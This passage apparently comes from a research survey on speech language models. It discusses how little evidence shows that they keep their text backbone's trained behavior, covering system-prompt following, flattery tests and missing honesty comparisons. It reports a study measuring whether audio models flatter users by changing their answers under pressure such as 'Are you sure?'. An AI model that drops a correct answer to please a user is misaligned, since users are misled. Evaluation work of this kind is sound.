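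Apart from the voice-agent tasks in τ-Voice, that reminder is also the closest these studies come to testing whether models obey system prompts when the user speaks. Speech-IFEval checks typed rules attached to a recording, which are easier for a frozen backbone to follow. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tests flattery by checking whether audio models change their answers when the user pressures them, for example by asking "Are you sure?". One of its experiments played the speech at half, normal and one and a half times normal speed. Across two flattery measures and two models, the correlations with speed ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, and only one was statistically significant. Speaking rate thus had at most a modest effect, but the experiment doesn't show whether a speech model flatters more than its text backbone.

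There seems to be no honesty test that compares one model's answers to the same questions in text and in speech. The privacy and fairness results don't include DiVA or DeSTA2.5-Audio either. So the published evidence that response matching preserves a text model's trained behavior consists almost entirely of models refusing blunt requests and following formatting rules.
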